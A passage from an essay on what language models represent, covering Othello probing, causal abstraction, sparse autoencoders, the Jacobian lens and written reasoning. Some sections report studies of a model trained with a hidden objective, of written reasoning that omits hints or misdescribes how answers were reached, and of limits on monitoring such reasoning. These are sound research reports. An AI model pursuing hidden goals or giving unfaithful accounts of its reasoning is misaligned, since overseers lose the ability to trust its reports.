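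These results are consistent with the editing experiments, because they concern how a model learns a new task, whereas the edits concern how it performs the old one. A model could use the squares to find legal moves without using them to learn arbitrary labels. But the results are evidence against calling the states a world model, if that means a model of the board usable for many purposes. Vafa and colleagues also tried more natural tasks, such as judging which player had more discs. Models that did better on their test learned these tasks better, so the scores aren't just a product of random labels.

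Yuan and Søgaard (2025) are more optimistic in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*. They trained seven language models on Othello and concluded that all of them had learned the layout of the board. The models reached up to 99% accuracy in a test that matched their features to the board without labelled examples, and these features were very similar across models. This makes it less likely that the 2022 result was peculiar to one model. But a model can represent the layout accurately and still rely on local rules, or fail to use the layout for anything new.

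### Standards for representation and for belief

Philosophers have proposed standards that help show which claims the Othello evidence supports. *Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) discusses two sets. Jacqueline Harding proposed three criteria in 2023 for when a pattern of activations represents a property for a particular task. Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein proposed four standards for when a language model's internal states count as beliefs, so they concern how the model represents truth. The Othello model has no sentences, but one can apply these standards to claims such as "E6 is mine".

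| Standard | Requirement | Othello model |
|---|---|---|
| Information (Harding) | The activations carry information about the property | Met, since probes recover nearly every square |
| Use (Harding) | The system uses that information for the task | Met for predicting legal moves |
| Misrepresentation (Harding) | The activations could be wrong about the property | Possible, but so far clear only in edited runs |
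| Accuracy (Herrmann and Levinstein) | The model mostly represents true claims as true | Met for most of the game, less well near the end |
| Coherence (Herrmann and Levinstein) | Its representations of related claims fit together | Mostly untested |
| Uniformity (Herrmann and Levinstein) | It represents truth in the same way across subjects | Not shown, because each square has its own directions |
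| Use (Herrmann and Levinstein) | The states guide the output as beliefs should | Met for legal moves, doubtful for new tasks |

Misrepresentation is the hardest of Harding's criteria to assess. After an edit, the model's internal state may correspond to a black disc on E6 although the moves played put a white one there, and the model predicts moves that would be illegal on the real board. The researchers caused this apparent error, so a better case would be an unedited model predicting an illegal move that would be legal on the board decoded by the probe. A version that Li and colleagues trained on championship games predicted an illegal move 5.17% of the time, so it should provide plenty of errors to examine. If the probe decoded a square incorrectly but the model's predicted moves were correct, the fault might lie in the probe.

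An earlier experiment by Levinstein and Herrmann illustrates why coherence matters. They trained probes to distinguish true from false statements using a language model's activations. The probes were between 72% and 97% accurate on ordinary statements, but did much worse on the same statements with "not" added, and some fell below chance. The probes had probably detected something that correlated with truth in the original statements.

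The same kind of test is harder to run on the Othello model. Its probes assign each square one of three states, so they can't label a square both "mine" and "yours". This simple kind of coherence comes from the probe, so it isn't evidence about the model.

### Yetman's case against lookup tables

Yetman uses the Othello model to argue that representations drive at least some language-model behaviour. The rival view is that language models work like enormous lookup tables, which store inputs together with suitable outputs. But the Othello model didn't fail on games with openings that weren't in its training games. A table of memorised games should fail on these, just as a multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12 can't give the answer to 13 × 12.

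Yetman's other example is Patel and Pavlick's colour experiment with GPT-3. After 60 examples, the correct name for a new colour code was among the model's top three answers 34% of the time. When the researchers changed all the codes but kept the relations among the colours, the figure was 36%. When they scrambled the codes at random, it dropped to 13%. The 36% result counts against the idea that the model was using a lookup table, because it was unlikely to have seen the changed pairs before.

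The Othello argument is slightly weaker than Yetman suggests. Yetman says the model never saw many of the possible boards, but Li and colleagues point out that different games can reach the same board. Removing one opening from the training data therefore removes sequences of moves but not necessarily the boards they lead to. Their test is still evidence against the model relying on a table of memorised sequences, because the model received only moves.

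Someone could defend a looser table that groups similar inputs. For example, a translation program might store "kitten" with the French word "chaton", then translate "kitty" the same way because the two words share pairs of letters. Yetman replies that the groups are themselves representations. That is fair, but it means the program represents only letters, not young cats. It also makes the conclusion more modest, because a table with approximate matching would count as representational.

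Yetman accepts that successful behaviour isn't enough to establish a representation. A driver who reaches an unfamiliar school may have used a map, but may also have tried every road or turned right at every junction. Yetman therefore argues that a state represents something if it meets four conditions: the state carries information about the thing, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables robust behaviour towards the thing, and the state plays a causal role in that behaviour. Probes test the first two conditions and interventions test the other two. Yetman concludes that the Othello model meets all four.

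Unlike Harding, Yetman counts a state as a representation without requiring that it could be wrong. A map that gets only the highways right can serve a driver who stays on them, and an accurate map can mislead someone who holds it the wrong way round. These examples show that accuracy alone doesn't explain success or failure. But the first map still gets the side streets wrong, so the examples give no reason to count a state as a representation if it could never be wrong.

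Yetman also objects to Harding's focus on a single task, because a map of Toronto should help explain journeys between any two points in the city. Vafa and colleagues' results fit Harding's approach better. We can say that the Othello model represents squares for finding legal moves, but we have much less reason to say it represents them for other purposes.

### States that a network never enters

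Interventions can mislead by putting a network into a state it would never reach on its own. Suppose we add a backup unit $c = \max(0, b - a)$ to the lamp network and make the output $y = a + c$. In every normal run $a$ and $b$ are equal, so $c$ is 0 and the output depends only on $a$. If the lamp is on and we set $a$ to 0, the backup unit becomes 1 and the output doesn't change. We might wrongly conclude that the network doesn't use $a$. If the lamp is off and we set $b$ to 1, the output turns on, and we might wrongly conclude that the network normally uses $b$.

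An interchange intervention has this problem too. Each value we insert occurs in some normal run, but the combination of $a = 0$ and $b = 1$ never does. Yet $a$ and $b$ always agreed in the original lamp network, so we had to break the link between them to learn anything about it. An unusual state therefore isn't a reason to reject every result that depends on it.

Yetman describes a similar case as overdetermination, in which either of two causes is enough for the result, and recommends running the network again with different states changed. In the lamp example, setting both units to 0 turns the output off, which shows that they can replace each other. It is harder to decide whether the network uses $b$, because this backup unit makes a difference only when $a$ fails, which doesn't happen in normal runs.

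The Othello edits create unusual states, including some for boards that no game can reach. But a network that had broken down would be unlikely to produce nearly the right set of legal moves for each edited board. The more specific a correct prediction about an edit is, the harder it is to explain the result as a side effect.

### When a mapping can fit any algorithm

The other serious difficulty concerns the translation between a network's states and an algorithm's variables. An example adapted from *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* illustrates it. Suppose a circuit for the four-number task has two middle units. Unit $d_1$ is 1 if the first pair match, and unit $d_2$ is 1 if the final answer is "yes". The output copies $d_2$, and nothing takes $d_1$ as input.

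Let $e$ be 1 when $d_1$ and $d_2$ are equal and 0 otherwise. The final answer is "yes" exactly when the two checks agree, so $e$ is 1 exactly when the second pair match. We can describe the layer by $d_1$ and $e$ without losing information. But changing $d_1$ while keeping $e$ fixed also means changing $d_2$, which changes the output. Under this description, every swap gives the answer that the algorithm with two checks predicts, and $d_1$ seems to matter even though nothing in the circuit reads it.

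Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove a much more general result. Researchers who use causal abstraction often allow a variable to correspond to a direction instead of particular units. They apply a reversible mapping to a layer's activations, swap some of the resulting numbers, and convert everything back. Sutter and colleagues show that if the mapping can be as complicated as one likes, any network that solves a task can count as implementing any algorithm for it, under five assumptions:

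- The possible inputs are countable, as all finite texts are.
- Every layer gives different activations for different inputs.
- Every layer has some activations that would produce each possible output.
- The network is large enough, and its layers are in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's steps.
- The network solves the task.

The second and third assumptions may explain why this is possible. If the activations preserve everything about the input, a sufficiently complicated mapping can compute the algorithm's variables itself. After a swap, it can produce activations that lead to the required answer. The researcher then credits the network with computation performed by the mapping.

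In experiments, Sutter and colleagues found that this could happen even when a network hadn't learned the task. They used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". Their algorithm first identifies the order of the names, then chooses the right name. Language models with random weights reached an interchange intervention accuracy of 100% when the mapping was complicated. Random networks scored over 80% on a version of the four-number task that used short lists of numbers.

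By contrast, for the largest language model, mappings limited to rotating and reflecting the activations came close to perfect accuracy only late in training, and their scores roughly followed the model's own progress on the task. But Sutter and colleagues still call the choice of mapping a dilemma. Networks may store some information in non-linear formats, which a simple mapping could miss, but a complicated mapping could find an algorithm that the network doesn't run.

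This repeats the problem of choosing a probe, and researchers can use some of the same remedies, such as comparing the score with that of a network with random weights. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* recommends considering generalisation and prediction when deciding which mappings to accept. A researcher could, for example, fit the mapping on one set of names and test it on different names and longer sentences. Sutter and colleagues measured accuracy on examples they hadn't used for fitting, so a test on more examples of the same kind would be too easy.

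The simpler Othello edits are less vulnerable to this objection. Nanda and colleagues added one fixed vector for each change to a square, so the edit itself could do little to work out the legal moves. The 2022 edits relied on a more flexible probe, but such probes did badly on an untrained network. Neither result shows how the model combines information about the squares, and a full account of its algorithm would still depend on which mappings researchers allow.

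## Which parts of a language model could be its representations

In the Othello experiments, the researchers knew which properties to look for because they knew the rules of the game. Nobody has a comparable list of properties for a language model that writes programs and answers medical questions. It also isn't obvious which parts of the model to examine. The candidates range from a single direction in one layer's activations to the whole trained model.

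Mallory argues in *Formats of representation in large language models* against looking for a single kind of vehicle or format. Natural languages contain names, sentences that can be true or false, and ways of marking a sentence as a question or a command. The nervous system also seems to combine several formats. Mallory's vehicles in a language model include directions in activation space and the distances between activations, which attention can compute. Some formats work like arbitrary labels, while others mirror a structure in the world.

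Six candidates differ widely in their vehicle, format and user:

| Candidate | Vehicle | Format | User |
|---|---|---|---|
| A direction | How far a vector lies along one line | A single number | Later layers |
| A curve | A vector's position on a bent line or loop | Order and distance along the curve | Attention and later layers that compare positions |
| A disposition | Many weights together, with no separate item | None of its own | Nothing reads it, though the whole network acts on it |
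| A state the model can put into words | A few directions, each linked to a word | Close to a short list of words | Many later parts of the network |
| Written reasoning | Tokens in the text | Sentences | The model at later steps, and people |
| The whole model | The trained network with its inputs and outputs | Probabilities for the next token | People |

### Directions and sparse autoencoders

The linear representation hypothesis holds that networks encode properties as directions in activation space. In 2024 Lewis Smith, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, distinguished a weak version, in which networks encode some of the properties they use as directions, from a strong version, in which they encode all of them as directions. If the strong version is true, a complete account of the computation would mention only directions and their effects on one another. Smith thinks the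 evidence supports only the weak version. Neither version implies that each direction has one meaning that people can understand.

Kiho Park, Yo Joong Choe and Victor Veitch gave the hypothesis a more exact form in 2024, which Bau (2024), in *Geometry of Distributed Representations*, explains. They treat a concept as a change, such as the change from "man" to "woman", and its direction as the difference between the model's output vectors for the two words. If two concepts can vary independently, as gender and language can, their directions should be at right angles. By the ordinary measure they often aren't, so Park and colleagues use a different one:

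$$\langle u, v \rangle = u^{T} C^{-1} v.$$

Here $C$ is the covariance matrix of the model's output vectors. For example, the ordinary product of (2, 1) and (2, −1) is 4 − 1 = 3, so they aren't at right angles. But suppose the two coordinates are uncorrelated, with variances of 4 and 1. The new product divides each term by the variance of its coordinate, which gives 4/4 − 1/1 = 0, so the vectors are now at right angles. Whether two directions count as independent therefore depends on which product is used to measure angles.

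A network may also use directions that aren't at right angles because it needs more directions than it has dimensions. A group at Anthropic led by Nelson Elhage and Chris Olah trained small networks to pass many properties through a narrow layer. When each property was absent from most inputs and the network included a nonlinear step, the layer represented more properties than it had dimensions, which is called superposition. For instance, a single unit can carry two properties if it computes $h = x_1 - x_2$ and the outputs are $\max(0, h)$ and $\max(0, -h)$. The outputs are right when only one property is present. When both are present to the same degree, $h$ is 0 and so are both outputs. If each property occurs independently in 1% of inputs, they occur together in only 1 input in 10,000.

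A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that researchers train to undo this packing. For an activation vector $h$, it computes

$$f = \max(0, W_e h + b_e), \qquad \hat{h} = W_d f + b_d.$$

The list $f$ is usually much longer than $h$. Training penalises both the difference between $\hat{h}$ and $h$ and the total size of the numbers in $f$, so the autoencoder has to rebuild each vector from a few entries. Each column of $W_d$ is a direction, and the columns together form a dictionary of features. Anthropic built one with 34 million entries. Researchers label an entry by reading the texts that give it a high number in $f$.

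Such a dictionary resembles the conventional AI notion in some respects. It contains separate items with labels, and the same item can turn up in any sentence. But the labels belong to the researchers, and an entry can be active to any degree. A sum of entries also has no grammar. Lewis Smith imagines a network with one direction for each of three colours and three shapes. An autoencoder with room for more than six entries may learn nine instead, one for each combination, such as "red circle". Six directions can't distinguish a red circle and a blue square from a blue circle and a red square, because the sum is the same:

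$$d_{\text{red}} + d_{\text{circle}} + d_{\text{blue}} + d_{\text{square}}.$$

A dictionary with a separate direction for each of the nine colored shapes can distinguish them, but it doesn't show that a red circle and a red square have something in common. The symbolic expressions `(RED CIRCLE)` and `(RED SQUARE)` share a part and keep it attached to the right shape. A network could do this with something like Smolensky's grids, but a list of active entries would leave out how they were combined. The dictionary therefore provides a vocabulary like the symbol model's, but not its way of building expressions.

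Evidence from 2025 on how useful these dictionaries are is mixed. Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues compared probes on 113 datasets, under difficult conditions such as few examples or wrong labels. Probes built from dictionary entries sometimes beat ordinary ones, but adding them to the available methods did not consistently improve results. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained autoencoders on the same part of the language model Llama 3 8B, changing only the random starting weights. Dictionaries with 131,000 entries shared only about 30% of their features.

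Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three teams succeeded, partly by using sparse autoencoders, although searching the training data also helped. The fourth team, which failed, had no access to the model's internals or its training data.

The 30% figure is a serious problem for the view that a dictionary is the network's own list of representations, because two copies of that list should match. The entries could still be real, since two autoencoders could learn different subsets of a larger set. But an autoencoder is trained only to rebuild activations, regardless of what later layers use, so finding out what uses an entry requires a separate intervention.

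### Circles and curves

A single direction can't show that Sunday is next to Monday, because a straight line has two ends. In 2024 Joshua Engels and colleagues found that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. In an idealised version, with Monday as day 0, day $k$ has the position

$$p_k = \left(\cos\frac{2\pi k}{7},\ \sin\frac{2\pi k}{7}\right).$$

If the days of the week are evenly spaced around a circle, moving two days ahead is a rotation by two sevenths of a turn. The midpoint of the straight line from Monday to Thursday is only 0.22 of a radius from the centre, where a vector hardly indicates any day.

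*The World Inside Neural Networks*, by the interpretability company Goodfire, describes an experiment in which researchers pushed activations through such gaps. They trained a model to predict the next picture of a car in a valley, and its vectors for the car's positions lay along a curve. When the researchers moved a vector along the curve, the car in the predicted picture moved smoothly over the hills. When they instead moved it in a straight line between two positions, the picture became garbled or the car jumped to a different place. This was a small image model, but the result shows that an edit along a straight line may fail because of the path chosen.

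A dictionary of directions can describe a curve without showing its shape. A probe that points towards Tuesday on the circle gives 1 for Tuesday and at most 0.62 for any other day, so seven separate entries could identify every day without recording their order. Goodfire found a similar case in a language model. Words that rhyme, or nearly rhyme, with "-ore" lay along one curve, from "door" at one end, through "car", to "wire" at the other. Rebuilding this curve took 23 dictionary entries. Their automatic labels included the word "Horde", tokens starting with "Mor" and descriptions of triangles, but none mentioned rhyme. Better labels might help, and Goodfire accepts that one can reconstruct the curve from the entries, but someone who read only the list of entries would probably miss the curve.

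The clearest example of a curved representation comes from a 2025 study by Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic. They had Claude 3.5 Haiku continue text with lines of a fixed width. The model receives tokens rather than characters, so it has to keep track of how many characters are in the current line. The researchers found that its activations encode this count as a position on a curve in a few dimensions. Attention heads, the separate units that carry out attention, then twist this curve to estimate how much room is left on the line, and the model compares that estimate with the length of the next word.

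In this case the researchers identified a vehicle, a format and a user. They also found character sequences that disturbed the counting and so affected the prediction of a line break. This is a plausible example of misrepresentation that occurs without anyone editing the activations. The Othello experiments did not clearly provide one.

Mallory explains why attention matters here. Attention multiplies vectors together, after adjusting each one, to decide how much one token should affect another. For two days on the circle, even the simplest such product depends only on how far apart they are:

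$$p_j \cdot p_k = \cos\frac{2\pi(j-k)}{7}.$$

The network can therefore compute with the relation between two vehicles. Like Lee and Calder, Mallory counts this as structural representation only if the computation exploits the relation. Otherwise the curve has only an analogue format. This restriction is useful because researchers can find attractive shapes in activations much more easily than they can find out what the shapes do.

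### Knowledge with no feature to find

Lewis Smith's main objection to the strong hypothesis is that some of a network's knowledge may be tacit, so that no particular state represents it. In the example below, which illustrates this idea from Dennett, a chess player may need an inner representation of the board, but must still use it to choose a legal move. The player could look up a stored rule for how knights move, but something then has to apply the rule. At some point, a mechanism must act correctly without consulting another representation.

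He adds the case of AlphaZero, a chess program that combines a neural network with a search through possible moves. Suppose it prefers one move to another because a search 200 moves deep found that the first leads to better positions on average. Some part of the program must record the decision, but perhaps no part records the reasons for it. Similarly, many accomplished musicians have known no music theory, and we needn't expect to find its concepts in their heads.

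A real feature may also explain less than it seems to. If a network has a feature that is active for Arabic text, saying that the network uses it to recognise Arabic doesn't explain how the network computes the feature. The network might check only for Arabic letters, or it might also respond to grammar. Lewis Smith points out that some directions could work like the counter in a program's loop, which has a clear job but corresponds to nothing in the input. Researchers who label features by looking at input texts would be baffled by such a direction.

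One proposal for making AI safer is to list all of a model's features and check whether any of them is dangerous. Even a complete list could miss deceptive behaviour, because a model might act deceptively without having a feature for deception. Similarly, many animals behave as if they had the goal of leaving as many descendants as possible, although no state inside them represents that goal.

The argument shows that tacit knowledge is possible, but not how much of it a language model has. Establishing that knowledge is tacit is also hard, because a method may fail to find a feature that exists. Lewis Smith says he would be fairly surprised to find a literal tree search inside a language model's weights. In a later review of his essay, he wrote that he should have been more confident in rejecting the strong hypothesis. That seems reasonable for the version that also requires every feature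 to have a simple meaning. One can reject that version and still expect many important properties to have explicit vehicles.

### States the model can put into words

If a model holds many different kinds of state, some may be more widely available inside it than others. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for states that a model could put into words if the occasion arose. Their method, the Jacobian lens, measures how a small change to an activation vector in one layer affects the final layer at the same token and later ones. They average these effects over positions and 1,000 prompts:

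$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right].$$

Multiplying by $W_U$, the matrix that turns final vectors into token scores, gives each token in the vocabulary its own direction. Averaging over many contexts picks out directions that tend to lead to a word across those contexts, rather than ones that happen to do so in a single context.

For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the "spider" component with one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. On 50 prompts that required a similar unstated step, swapping components this way produced the expected new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

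To check whether these directions have a special role, Gurnee and colleagues also obtained vectors for concepts without the lens. They divided each vector into a part that a few lens directions could reproduce and a remainder. The first part typically accounted for only 6–7% of the variance in the experiment on verbal reports and about 10–15% in the one on reasoning. They then swapped one concept for another using each part separately:

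| What the researchers swapped | New concept among the top five reports | New answer ranked first in reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Lens directions themselves | 88% | 60% |
| The part that lens directions reproduce | 59% | 61% |
| The remainder | 5% | 28% |
| The remainder, with the relevant lens components held fixed | 0% | 6% |

A small part of the vector therefore accounts for most of the model's performance on these tasks, which confirms that a state's share of the variance is a poor guide to its importance.

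Different computations in the model also use the same directions. Replacing "France" with "China" in the middle layers changed the model's answers about the capital, the language and the continent. Of 192 swaps with countries, months, animals and numbers, 76 produced the expected answer, and 101 did at double the strength. Swaps of number words worked poorly. The model may compute with small numbers elsewhere, or its directions for numbers may not match the words for them.

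Other tasks didn't depend on these states. When the researchers swapped the directions for "Spanish" and "French", the model identified a Spanish passage as French and gave "Bonjour" instead of "Hola" as the word for "hello", but it still continued the passage in Spanish. In the line-width task, the lens showed no numbers while the model was only continuing the text, and swapping numbers didn't change where it broke the line. When asked for the length of a line, the model answered 46, and a swap changed the answer to 65. The earlier study had found the count on a curve, which is a format this lens doesn't read, so the count's absence from the lens doesn't make it tacit.

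The term "global workspace" comes from a theory of the brain in which many specialised processes share information by making it available to one another. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares this with the difference between a deliberate plan, which people can describe, and the control of breathing, which they mostly don't notice. Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), a group that includes two neuroscientists who developed the theory, welcome the parallel in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. But they point out that the model's workspace has no dedicated units and largely lacks the self-sustaining activity found in brains. They are also intrigued that its activations are "spiky", with a few strong values and many weak ones, as one would expect if a continuous system were imitating discrete symbols.

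Of the internal candidates, these directions come closest to the old notion of a symbol, because they have something like names, many parts of the network can use them, and swapping them has predictable effects. But the experiments found words rather than expressions, and they don't show how the model would distinguish John loving Mary from Mary loving John. They also don't establish that the model has experiences, a question on which Gurnee and colleagues take no position.

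The lens also limits what can be found. It assigns directions only to concepts that fit in a single token, and it selects those directions by their effects on the words the model produces. It shows almost nothing meaningful in the first third of the network, which could mean that those layers have no such states or that the method fails there. Even where the lens works, the label "spider" is only the word that a direction tends to produce. Swaps can't establish what the direction represents, just as they couldn't for the wolf unit.

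Neel Nanda, whose comments appear with those of Dehaene and colleagues, tested the method with two co-workers on an open model, Qwen 3.6 27B. They reproduced the main findings, some only weakly, but not the results on poetry and arithmetic. In questions with an unstated step, swapping the final answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate concept. Swapping the intermediate concept may therefore work by partly changing the answer, since France and Paris may share a general direction for "Frenchness". In Claude, swaps of the intermediate concept took effect earlier in the network than swaps of the answer, which counts against this explanation. Nanda suspects that the questions for Qwen were too easy. He accepts that models have a kind of working memory, and expects the lens to help researchers form hypotheses about a model's behaviour, though with many false positives. He notes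 that it did moderately better than sparse autoencoders in some settings when tested with an automated auditor.

### Written reasoning

Many language models write out intermediate steps before they answer. Each new token becomes part of the input for the next, so the model uses text it has just produced. This text has the properties that Agre found in writing on paper, so the sentences clearly exist, but researchers still need to test whether their ordinary meaning matches the process that produces the answer.

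In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic put hints about the answer into multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. These models are no longer current, but the result shows that a sensible-looking text can omit something that determined the answer.

Dehaene and colleagues cite another 2025 result from Anthropic, in which Jack Lindsey and others studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds. When asked how it had added 36 and 59, the model described carrying the one, as children learn to do. Inside the network, however, one pathway had estimated the size of the sum while another had worked out the last digit. The model wrote its description after giving the answer, so the description was a mistaken explanation, not a record of steps the model had used.

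The steps a model writes out can still help it reach an answer. Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten strongest lens directions at each token across a range of layers. The model then did badly on school mathematics problems when it had to answer directly, but much less badly when it could write out its working. They suggest that the text held intermediate results that the model would otherwise have had to keep in its activations. If so, the text is a representation that the model uses, even if it leaves out other influences on the answer.

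A model needs the text more when the task is harder. On the problem (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed Opus 4.5 reaching 21, then 42, then 49 in successive layers, with nothing written down. Nanda argues that writing allows many more sequential steps than one pass through the layers, so a model is more likely to write out its intermediate results on the hardest tasks. He expects reading this text to become a less reliable way to monitor models, because more capable ones can do more in a single pass.

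### Reading out attitudes to propositions

We could not tell what a model takes to be true from a complete list of the words in its workspace. The philosopher David Chalmers proposed in 2025 that interpretability should aim at propositional attitudes, such as believing that it is hot outside or wanting a door to be open. An attitude combines a proposition, which can be true or false, with a stance towards it. One goal, which he calls "thought logging", is to keep a running record of all of a system's relevant attitudes. An entry might record that the model believes, with probability 0.8, that the user is a doctor.

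Current methods supply only parts of such an entry. When Gurnee and colleagues gave a model suspicious search results, the lens showed words such as "fake" and "injection", a term for instructions planted in a text to mislead a model. These words would fit a log entry that the model believed the results were fake, that it was considering whether they were, or that it expected the user to ask. Researchers would have to find how the network connects "fake" with the results and how it uses the combination to choose between these entries. Nanda's group found a possible sign of an attitude in Qwen, where the lens often showed Chinese phrases meaning "what does this mean" at ambiguous sentences. Suppressing these phrases made the model more likely to miss puns, though Nanda calls these findings preliminary.

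An objection to Chalmers's proposal is that it assumes content is sentence-like. The position on the curve for line length might be near 42, and it shifts smoothly as the line grows. A log would have to record this as "the line has 42 characters" or "the line has between 40 and 44 characters", and nothing about the curve determines which sentence is right. Haugeland made the same objection about the silhouette of the Earth.

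A proposition may describe a model's state accurately even if the state has no parts like those of a sentence. For example, people can truthfully say that a map shows a church north of a river. Such descriptions are enough for many purposes, including checking whether a model has mistaken a user for a doctor. But one map supports countless such sentences, so a log of everything would be either endless or limited to what someone selected for the reader. Logging states as propositions works best where the network processes a claim as a unit, for instance by storing it, treating it as uncertain or inferring other claims from it. Researchers would need to show this for each kind of entry rather than assume it because the log is written in sentences.

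### The whole model as a representation for its users

The remaining candidate is the whole model. Ruyant, in *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, treats a language model the way philosophers of science treat a scientific model or a city map, as a tool people use to learn about something else. On this view, the representation's users are people, so nothing inside the network needs to read it.

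Ruyant compares three views of what determines what something represents: similarity, users' intentions, and norms of appropriate use. Similarity fits language models badly because training gives them a mixture of grammar, facts and habits rather than the structure of any one thing. The view based on intentions can't account for misuse. Someone who tries to find their way around Brussels with a map of Lisbon is misusing the map, and their intention doesn't make it a bad map of Brussels. Ruyant therefore prefers norms, and concludes that a language model represents a class of appropriate texts, which its makers define when they select training data and reward some answers over others.

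On this account, a chatbot's output shows how a conversation might go if it followed those norms. Users take part in a fiction, although they can use the text as a real email or program. A false answer that fits the norms would not misrepresent the world, because the model does not represent the world. Ruyant notes that Mallory reached the same conclusion about chatbots in 2023 by asking how their words could have meaning.

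Two of Ruyant's reasons for excluding the world from what a language model represents are weak. The first is that tokens often aren't meaningful units, since a model may split "undesired" into "und", "es" and "ired", and parts of words don't stand for parts of things. But the letters of a printed word don't stand for parts of things either, and printed sentences still describe the world. His second reason is that a model trained on texts should represent something about texts. But people learn about distant countries by reading books.

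According to Ruyant, both makers and established practice can set norms. If companies offer language models as sources of information, and people routinely check the answers against the facts and complain about errors, that practice could make the world part of what the models represent. Ruyant regards such use as misuse that vendors encourage, but a norm-based theory needs a way to distinguish widespread misuse from a new norm.

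Deciding whether a language model as a whole represents anything wouldn't settle what its activations represent. A ship's chart represents a harbour for the navigator, even though no part of the chart uses any other part. Similarly, a language model could represent appropriate texts for the people who use it, while a curve in its middle-layer activations represents the length of a line of text for the attention heads that use the curve.
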